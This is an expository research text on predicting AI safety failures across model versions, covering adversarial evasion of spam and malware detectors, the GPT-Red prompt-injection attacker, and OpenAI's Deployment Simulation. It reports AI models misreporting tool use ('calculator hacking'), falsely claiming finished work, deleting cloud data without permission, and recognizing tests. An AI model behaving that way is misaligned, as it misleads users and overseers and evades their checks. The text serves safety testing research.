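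Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts to four commercial models and their successors, and had people rate the answers. Mistral's Pixtral models gave the most harmful answers in both generations and Anthropic's Claude models the fewest. But harmful answers became more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5, and somewhat less common in Pixtral and Qwen. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, which may explain part of their increase. Different groups of people rated the two generations, so differences between raters could also account for some of the change.

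These results could help a tester decide which company's models to test first. They are much less useful for choosing prompts, because both studies compare only overall rates. In the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, new safety data alone changed which prompts caused failures. A new generation usually involves new pretraining as well, so a shared brand name is little reason to expect the old ranking of prompts to hold.

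## Attackers who change what they do

A patch changes the model where testers found failures, but an attacker changes the inputs, moving them towards whatever the predictor scores as safe. Ordinary drift, such as the change in programmers' habits at OpenStack, isn't an attempt to fool the predictor, so it has no particular tendency to move inputs that way.

When an attacker chooses the inputs, a predictor's past accuracy puts no limit on its future error. Suppose a predictor wrongly scored 1 in 10,000 of yesterday's inputs as safe. If tomorrow's inputs are similar, it will make this mistake at about the same rate. But an attacker who finds one of those inputs can send many variations of it, and the predictor may be wrong about all of them.

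### Spammers and a spam filter

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described the problem of attackers adapting to a classifier as a game between the classifier and an adversary. They pointed out that learning methods designed for concept drift don't solve this problem, because those methods allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

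Their example was a filter that adds up the evidence from each word in an email and blocks the email if the total is above a cut-off. A spammer can alter a blocked email x into another version x′, but the changes have a total cost W(x, x′). For example, the new wording may sell less. The spammer finds the cheapest version that gets past the filter and sends it if

$$W(x, x') < \Delta U$$

where ΔU is the gain from getting the email through. Otherwise the spammer leaves the email alone.

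Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails that the list had received. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam email that got through and lost 1 point for each change. In one version of the game, the spammer could only add words, and in another, they could only replace words with synonyms.

| Filter | Spammer's changes | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate emails blocked |
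|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Adversary-aware | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

For each email, the adversary-aware filter adds up the probabilities of the original spam emails that a spammer would have turned into that email. It did very well against spam with added words, but it was given the spammer's exact options and costs, and a real developer would have to guess the costs. The simulated spammer's changes were also chosen to fool the ordinary filter, not the adversary-aware one.

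The same ordinary filter worked well despite a change that nobody had designed to defeat it. When Dalvi and colleagues trained it on the linguistics list and tested it on a second collection, of emails about conferences and jobs, it did only slightly worse than a filter trained on the second collection.

A spammer who wants to do as little work as possible stops altering an email once it passes the filter, so much of the altered spam should score just below the cut-off. Someone who checked some of the emails in that range would probably find it, at least until the spammers learned how far below the cut-off the checks went.

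### Right about yesterday, wrong about today

The cost rule can also reverse a failure predictor's ranking. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests a day, and testers can check 1,000 of them before the answers go out. Attackers gain 20 from each harmful answer. Each request costs them 1 to write in style A, 4 in style B and 25 in style C. Many harmless requests use the same styles.

| Style | Cost to attackers | Requests a day | Failures yesterday | Failures today |
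|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | about 1,000 | 120 | 2 |
| B | 4 | about 1,000 | 2 | 120 |
| C | 25 | about 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | – | about 7,000 | 8 | 8 |

A predictor trained on yesterday's failures gives style A a 12% risk and style B 0.2%. It is perfectly calibrated for yesterday's requests, and checking every style A request that day would have had a lift of about 9. The testers start checking every style A request. When the attackers notice that style A no longer works, they switch to style B, which still costs them much less than they gain. Nobody uses style C, because it costs more than a success is worth. The testers' 1,000 checks now find 2 of the 130 failures, while 1,000 random checks would find about 13.

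The model hasn't changed, but the failure rate for style B has risen from 0.2% to 12%. If style is the predictor's only feature, that rise is concept drift. If its features could also distinguish attacks in style B from harmless requests in the same style, the change would be covariate shift, and a predictor trained on enough of those attacks might have stayed accurate.

### Malware detectors in time order

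The best long-term measurements with real attackers come from Android malware. A malware detector scores apps by how likely they are to be malicious, which helps a company decide which ones to inspect. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to the Google Play store, while an average company can review about 80 by hand. Unlike a model's failures, an app's malicious behaviour doesn't depend on which model is under test, so a detector gets worse because the apps change.

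*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two well-known malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malware. When the apps were split at random into training and test sets, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the scores were 0.58 and 0.32.

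Random splits inflate the results because malware comes in families of similar apps. A random split puts members of nearly every family in the training data, including families that didn't yet exist when the older test apps came out. An unrealistically high share of malware can also hide the decline. With 90% malware in both the training and test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even when it was trained on older apps and tested on newer ones.

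To summarize a detector's decline, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the detector's score in month k, and there are N months, then

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k)+f(k+1)}{2}$$

AUT (area under time) is the average height of the curve that joins the monthly scores. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three months has an AUT of (0.75 + 0.45)/2 = 0.6, the same as one that scores 0.6 every month. A company therefore can't tell from AUT when to retrain.

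MaMaDroid's monthly scores fell fastest. Drebin did better than a third detector, a deep neural network, for the first few months, but the network had the higher AUT over 24 months, at 0.64. All three detectors' scores dropped in the last three months, partly because the dataset has fewer apps from that period.

The detectors erred mostly by missing malware. Over the 24 months, Drebin's precision averaged 0.75 and its recall 0.48, while MaMaDroid's averaged 0.77 and 0.20. Evasion could produce this pattern, but so could too high a cut-off. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in MaMaDroid's training data from a tenth to a half, its recall rose to 0.60 and its precision fell to 0.50.

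Retraining Drebin each month on fresh labels raised its AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. Each month, the researchers labeled the 1% of apps it was least certain about, 709 in total. Labeling 10% a month raised its AUT to 0.80, and labeling all 71,988 apps raised it to only 0.82. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, adds that detectors may be inconsistent over time even with retraining.

### Longer records and other datasets

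Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, extended the record to 2025 with 858,859 apps. They trained several detectors on apps from 2013. These are the average results for one of them, which uses features such as the permissions an app requests:

| Test years | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.32 | 0.85 |

F1 fell by about two thirds, but AUC was still 0.85 on apps 5 to 12 years newer than the training data. As with the probes for harmful prompts, the ranking held up better than the cut-off, although the AUC varied considerably from year to year. With 400 newly labeled apps a month, the better of two updating methods scored about 0.71 on the last period.

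The size of the decline also depends on the dataset. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran four tests in which they trained Drebin on one year's apps and tested it on the next year's. Its AUT ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 on one dataset and from 0.85 to 0.91 on another that covers the same years. In a separate experiment that wasn't split by time, Drebin scored 0.78 when trained and tested on Google Play apps, but 0.27 when tested on apps from other stores. If researchers collect their newer apps from different stores, they may mistake the effect of the store for drift.

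A detector that doesn't learn from past malware might avoid the decline. *Moirae* (2026) compares detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 with a system of AI agents that analyzes how each app behaves when it runs. One trained detector was 92% accurate on apps from 2017 but 62% accurate on those from 2021, while the agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. But the language models behind the agents may have learned about this malware from later reports, which could make the comparison unfair. The agents also missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, partly because some apps show malicious behavior only under certain conditions.

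### Separating evasion from ordinary change

Much of this decline may be unrelated to evasion. Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless apps had moved further from their 2013 values than those of malware, probably because programming tools and the Android system had changed.

The two causes, deliberate evasion and natural change, are hard to separate because malware writers also update their apps for ordinary reasons. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a contest that scored detectors separately on deliberate attacks and on natural change over time. But the changes in real malware over time include whatever its writers did to avoid detection.

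In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating them. They trained a detector on a year of files, mostly Windows programs, and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. They also collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of malicious files for a random one.

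| Malicious files in the test | Share malicious | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, next 12 weeks | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from the training data | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Files that every antivirus product first missed | 2% | 0.572 |

The first row isn't comparable with the others, because a high score is much easier to get when half the files are malicious. In the last two rows, which are comparable, the missed files were much harder to detect than new families, even though they made up a larger share of the test. Age can't be the main reason, because Joyce and colleagues drew the missed files from the whole collection period, most of which overlaps with the training year.

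Some of those files may have escaped by luck rather than design. The way they were selected also makes them hard to detect, since a detector is likely to miss many of the files that 70 other products missed. Still, the results suggest that a few months of ordinary change did little harm, while files that had already escaped other defences remained a serious problem.

Retraining a detector to keep it up to date can make it more vulnerable to attackers. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained Android detectors to resist deliberately altered malware. Standard retraining on newer apps restored the accuracy these detectors had lost over time, but removed some of their resistance. A modified form of retraining preserved both accuracy and resistance.

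### A tester trained against successive models

Attackers can also adapt to each new version of a language model, and so can an automated tester. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, in which an outsider tries to redirect an AI agent through material the agent reads. Unlike a failure predictor, GPT-Red writes new inputs and revises them after seeing how the target responds.

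*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker of the same name, trained against a group of models that were learning to resist it at the same time. GPT-Red's success against a given model dropped when that model learned to resist its current approach, and recovered when GPT-Red found another. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to help train each main model since GPT-5.2. In a fixed set of test scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with every model from GPT-5.3 onwards, to below 4% for GPT-5.6.

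Old attacks would have given a more reassuring result. The scenarios came from a 2025 competition in which people had attacked AI models. When Wallace and colleagues replayed those people's attacks on GPT-5.6, every one failed. A tester with only this record would have reported a failure rate of zero, while GPT-Red still found some failures in the same scenarios. On harder tests, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attempts, depending on the test. (Grading errors account for some of the failures.)

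In an early training run against nine fixed models, attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the others. Attacks saved from GPT-Red's training succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, so a record of recent attacks may be more useful for testing old models than a record of older ones is for testing new models.

The 4% figure may be too low for other attackers, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and might do worse against different ones. It may also be too high for real use, because the exercise left out the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products.

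### Attackers who reuse what they have

Real attackers often have no reason to invent new attacks. Under the cost rule, they should keep using cheap attacks as long as those work on someone, so a ranking of past attacks keeps some of its value.

Data on malware support this argument. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 malware families, and 12 of them accounted for 34% of the malicious files. In the last 12 weeks of the data, fewer than 1% of the malicious files came from new families with at least ten members. That figure leaves out very small families and files without a family label, but reuse was clearly common. Companies also told Chow and colleagues that malware still circulates years after it first appears.

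Old attacks can start working again. When Dalvi and colleagues repeated their game over many rounds, the spammers added harmless-looking words until the filter associated those words with spam. The spammers then dropped the words, the filter stopped associating them with spam, and the spammers started using them again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Developers therefore have a reason to keep testing old attacks after they stop working.

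But a record of common attacks is a better guide to what attackers will try than to what will succeed. An attacker can send old malware to millions of phones and profit from the few without protection. For a developer testing one well-defended model, those attempts matter less than the rare new ones that succeed. The attacks replayed from the 2025 competition are an extreme case, since they no longer caused any failures in GPT-5.6. The old ranking in the experiment with 30 safety tests was also hard to beat until the developer added a defence.

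### Secrecy and random checks

Keeping the predictor secret may slow attackers down, but they can learn about it from its decisions. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek developed algorithms that learn enough about a hidden classifier to evade it, and showed that the algorithms worked on simple spam filters. McFadden and colleagues gave an automated attacker only the label each malware detector assigned, malicious or harmless, and it still evaded seven detectors 79% of the time on average.

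Developers can probably hide a predictor more easily if they use it only before release, because outsiders never see its predictions. But outsiders can still find out which attacks work on the released model, and therefore what the testing missed.

Random checks don't depend on keeping the method secret. In the example with three styles, suppose the testers check a random 57% of style A requests and 43% of style B requests, which still takes about 1,000 checks. An attack in style A gets through 43% of the time and earns 20 × 0.43 − 1 = 7.6 on average, while an attack in style B gets through 57% of the time and earns 20 × 0.57 − 4 = 7.4. Attackers therefore do slightly better by staying with style A, where the testers catch 57% of their attacks. Publishing the percentages wouldn't change this, as long as attackers can't tell which requests the testers will pick.

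The testers need to know the attackers' costs to choose those percentages, and costs can change. If a new tool cuts the cost of style C from 25 to 5, each attack in that style earns 15 because nobody checks it, so the attackers will all switch to it. McFadden and colleagues found a similar weakness in detectors they had trained to resist altered malware. The detectors became easier to evade as attackers gained capabilities that the training had not included. If the testers had reserved 50 of their daily checks for random requests in style C, they would find about six failures on the first day after the attackers switched.

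## Replaying ordinary use instead of choosing hard inputs

Most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it. To estimate how often a new model will misbehave with them, a developer can test it on a random sample of real conversations, without using a failure predictor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The method, Deployment Simulation, takes the openings of past conversations, has the new model write the next reply in each, and counts how often the replies are failures. It doesn't use a ranking learned from past failures, which could go out of date, but the conversations can also go out of date.

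### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and add any important ones to the list of categories.
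4. Fix the instructions that an automatic grader will follow for each category, and count the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecasts.

For the ChatGPT experiments, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. Software removed account identifiers and other identifying information first.

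Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures can be calculated without weighting the messages. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader, and it also read the new model's reasoning when checking for deception and similar behaviour. Because the same grader is used for both the forecast and the later rate, comparing the two can't reveal a type of failure that the grader always misses.

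### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held from August 2025 to March 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as harassment, help with violent crime and lying about the results of a tool. They made their forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before they knew the outcomes.

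The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on April 20, one day before any of its members looked at the outcomes.

OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error factor of 1.5 for its forecasts. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21.

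Forecasting that every rate would stay the same from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 did about as well as the simulation. This forecast also has a median error factor of about 1.5, calculated from the paper's rates. The simulation was not significantly better on the scoring rule that Williams and colleagues chose in advance (p = 0.66).

The two methods were wrong about different kinds of failure. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies, close to the simulation's prediction of 198. But the simulation predicted a rate of 127 for fabricated facts when the actual rate was 322, and GPT-5.2's rate of 268 would have been a better guess.

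Eleven categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of them. It was closer in only three of the other nine. The comparison favours the simulation in the first group because the no-change forecast is, by definition, off by a factor of at least 1.5 there, and a developer can't know before release which group a category will fall into. Still, developers most need to know about large increases before release, and a no-change forecast can never predict them.

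### Compared with prompts chosen for difficulty

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI uses in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. These prompts are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), they centre on cases that existing models did not yet handle well, so error rates on them don't represent average use. Running them on a new model is much like rerunning the inputs ranked most likely to make an older model fail.

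To turn a score on the hard prompts into a rate in real use, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

Here x is the share of hard prompts on which a model failed, and q is its failure rate in real use. Putting GPT-5.4's x into each line gives a forecast of its q. Each line is fitted to only three points, so the forecasts are fragile. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for the nine categories that have hard prompts.

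| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast from hard prompts | GPT-5.4, forecast from simulation | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
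| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation was closer in six of the nine categories. Its median error factor on them was about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the hard prompts. The no-change forecast did slightly better than both, at about 1.4. The hard prompts' worst forecasts were for non-violent wrongdoing, which was 16 times too low, and extremism, which was at least 30 times too low.

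The statistical evidence that the simulation forecasts better than the hard prompts is moderate. Its forecasts filed before release were not significantly better (p = 0.13), but the revised ones were (p = 0.006). Williams and colleagues then fixed a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, which left p at 0.047. They had already seen the outcomes by then, and they don't count that result as confirmation.

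The simulation was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Nine categories and three updates give 27 changes to predict:

| | Simulation | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller changes | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Neither method did much better than a coin toss on the smaller changes. On the large ones, three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model passed every hard prompt, so the scores couldn't be used to predict a direction. Of the ten remaining large changes, the simulation got nine right and the hard prompts got seven, a much smaller gap than with extremism included.

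### Why a hard set misleads about a new model

The extremism prompts were no longer hard, and all four models passed them. But the failure rate in real use rose from 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4. A test set built from old failures can't show an increase in failures in conversations that the old models handled well.

Non-violent wrongdoing had the opposite problem, in that the improvement was mostly limited to the test. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate on the hard prompts fell from 7.7% to zero, but the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4. The narrow patch in the worked example had the same effect.

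A set of hard prompts also doesn't reflect how often each situation comes up. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The new model may be worse at a few difficult requests and better at the common ones.

None of this counts against using ranking to find failures, which is what the hard prompts are for. Williams and colleagues also didn't test ranking at its best, because they didn't compare their method with a weighted sample like the one Uesato and colleagues used.

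A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, which gives real conversations another advantage over tests that people write from scratch. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations from each traditional test they tried. The Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations, so test recognition probably doesn't explain why they predicted less well.

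### A failure that earlier models hadn't shown

GPT-5.1 introduced a form of misbehaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. A predictor trained on GPT-5's failures would have had no examples to learn from. But when Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1, their automatic search found the behaviour.

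They call the evidence limited because they ran that search in hindsight and on a fairly common behaviour. They had no other case to test it on, since this was the only significant new misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT over the period.

For GPT-5.4, they assumed that the search would catch any new behaviour that occurred at least 10 times in about 700,000 real conversations. On that assumption, it would very probably find any new behaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations, and it found none. The searches before release used roughly 200,000 conversations, which would put the limit nearer 1 in 10,000.

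### Where the errors came from

Calculator hacking was also the forecast that missed by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and there were 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues took real GPT-5.4 conversations and had GPT-5.4 write new replies. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as the software that runs the model or the tools it uses. To measure the effect of a change in what users ask, they also had GPT-5.4 write replies in GPT-5.2's conversations and compared the two sets of replays.

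Most of the largest errors came from imperfect simulation of the software environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So the covariate shift between these two releases, about three months apart, caused less error than the imperfect simulation. This is encouraging because developers can improve the simulation but can't control what people will ask.

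Ordinary use is harder to replay when the model is an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, this second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. An automatic judge was shown a real session and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. When the second model didn't have these resources, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

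Later results for coding agents are promising. OpenAI reports in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that a simulation predicted serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real use inside the company found an increase of similar size. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

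According to the same GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the observed rates. Publishing a forecast in advance is of little use if the developer doesn't also keep a way to measure the outcome.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. The public data correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time.

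Sheahan and Carroll (2026) studied more models in a companion analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, and found that the WildChat conversations triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did. An old conversation can therefore reveal a new failure, as long as the request still resembles what people ask today.

Predictions from the public data were much worse for six categories that are closer to the work of agents, such as false claims of finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large there as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include these six, so the two figures probably use different kinds of average. Still, it makes sense that public data made up of short chats from 2023 would be a poor guide to how agents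 behave.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these had also been tested with Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic that generates difficult conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked the 11 models in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.97). So a difficult test may be enough to decide which model behaves better overall, even if it can't predict how often each will misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's totals may mostly reflect common failures, in which case the agreement is little evidence about the serious ones.

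### What a replay can miss

A random sample contains few rare events. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at failures that occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, and a developer would need to simulate about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some of the forecasts above also rest on very few cases, such as the 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism, which corresponds to two or three replies in about 200,000 conversations.

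In past conversations, people's messages also respond to the old model's replies. Replaying only the last message won't show where a conversation would have gone if the new model had steered it differently ten messages earlier. This could matter for behaviour that builds slowly, such as encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot emotionally. The simulation predicted 10.6 such cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 32.1, although the environment could equally have caused the gap. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

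People may also use a more capable model for different things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Conversations with earlier models may contain few tasks long enough to provoke such failures.

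Deliberate misuse is probably under-represented. The ChatGPT sample excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, API use, and everyone who had refused permission to use their data. Someone planning a crime has good reasons to be in one of those groups. The attacks in the sample were also written for the old model, and in a replay the attacker can't respond to the new model's refusal. GPT-Red's results against GPT-5.6 showed that an attacker who adapts can succeed even when all the old attacks fail.

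The grader may also become less reliable as models change. It detects some kinds of deception by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both the forecast and the rate measured after release could then fall because the grader misses more deception.

### Where ranking inputs still wins

Ranking is better for collecting examples of a rare failure. To get 100 examples of a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a developer has to generate and grade about a million random replies. Ranking with the lift of 6 from the worked example would reduce that to about 170,000.

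The difference matters most when people must grade the replies. If experts can judge only 1,000 replies, a random sample will contain 0.1 of these failures on average. A predictor would need a lift of 100 to find ten. That is a large lift, but the predictors for simulated agents exceeded it. Replay is practical at OpenAI's scale because a language model grades the replies.

Ranking also works on inputs that hardly anyone has sent yet, such as a dangerous request that uses a new attack. Developers whose product is too new to have past conversations can use ranking too, as long as they have failures from another model to learn from.

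OpenAI still uses both approaches. It ran the Challenging Prompts alongside the simulation for GPT-5.6, and it has since described LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick the conversations most worth evaluating.

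## Running a prioritized safety test when the predictor will age

Developers who rank inputs also have to decide how much of the budget to spend on checking the ranking. If they spend nothing, one predictor's mistakes can carry over to the next, because a predictor learns only from tested inputs.

In the worked example, a tester who runs only the top 1,000 inputs finds 120 failures. Since these are the only known failures, the predictor appears to have 100% recall, when its real recall is 60%. If the tester trains the next predictor on these results, the training data will include none of the 80 failures among the other 9,000 inputs, and the new predictor will probably rank similar inputs low again.

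### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem called verification bias, where estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy can be wrong because doctors give the definitive test to only some patients.

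*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail decisions to illustrate the problem. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back for trial. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same problem in lending, where a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan.

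*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which the labeled cases are enough to work out the results for all cases. First, every case must have a real chance of being labeled, which isn't true if testers run only the top of a ranking. Second, among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of which to label must be unrelated to the outcome. A judge can break this second condition by reacting to something that isn't in the file, and a tester can break it by choosing prompts on a hunch. Having a computer draw the cases at random satisfies both conditions.

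Without such a draw, the problem is hard to fix afterwards. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why the standard corrections for biased samples often fail, even when the records include everything relevant. It proposes filling in missing outcomes for cases on which experts consistently agree. In AI testing, that could mean counting an input as a pass because every expert would have skipped it, which is risky after the model has changed.

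### How the loop can run away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the loop with a simple model of police patrols. An urn contains red balls for one district and black balls for another. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching district. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour there were at the start. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the district with the 11% rate.

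It makes sense for a tester who wants to find failures to spend every test on the group with an 11% failure rate. Ensign and colleagues instead aimed to send patrols to each district in proportion to its crime. The danger for testers comes later, when a new version of the model changes the failure rates and nobody is testing the other group.

For example, suppose a chatbot fails on 4% of medical questions and 4% of coding questions, and testers run 1,000 questions a week. Their records contain 60 medical failures and 20 coding failures, only because earlier testers ran three times as many medical questions. If the testers split the next week's questions in proportion to these counts, they run 750 medical questions and find about 30 failures, and run 250 coding questions and find about 10. The totals are now about 90 and 30, which is still three to one, so on average the testers will keep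 running three times as many medical questions even though the chatbot fails equally often on both kinds.

Dividing failures by tests solves this, because it gives 4% for both groups. Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy with a similar effect. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the police would ignore 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other district. This is a version of the inverse weighting that testers use to estimate failure rates.

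Neither remedy works for a group that gets no tests. Suppose the testers estimate failure rates of 4.1% on medical questions and 3.9% on coding questions, so they run only medical questions. Then an update raises the coding rate to 12%. The table compares the average number of failures they find with the average under a plan that always keeps 100 tests for the lower-ranked group.

| Weekly plan | Before the update | First week after | Later weeks |
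|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tests on the top group | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 900 on the top group, 100 on the other | 40 | 48 | 112 |

In the first week after the update, the testers find about 12 failures in the 100 reserved tests instead of the expected 4. Chance alone would produce that many only about once in 1,000 weeks, so they switch to coding questions, which they would never have known to do under the first plan.

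Reports of failures that people found without using the predictor can weaken the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. The district with more incidents should have received 57% of the patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it. User complaints could help AI testers in the same way, as long as users notice the failures.

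### Before the new model arrives

A developer can prepare for an aging predictor as follows:

1. Freeze the predictor before anyone runs the new model. Save the scores, the cut-off and the list of inputs to test.
2. Divide the budget between top-ranked inputs, an audit sample (inputs drawn at random, ignoring the predictor's scores) and a search for new kinds of failure.
3. Run both the old and the new version of the model on the audit sample.
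4. Compare the predictor's lift and calibration on the two versions, and decide whether to go on using it.

If testers adjust a predictor to fit the new model's failures and then measure it on those same failures, they will overestimate how well it predicts. Freezing the predictor before testing prevents this. Testers can still update a second copy as results come in and use it to choose later tests.

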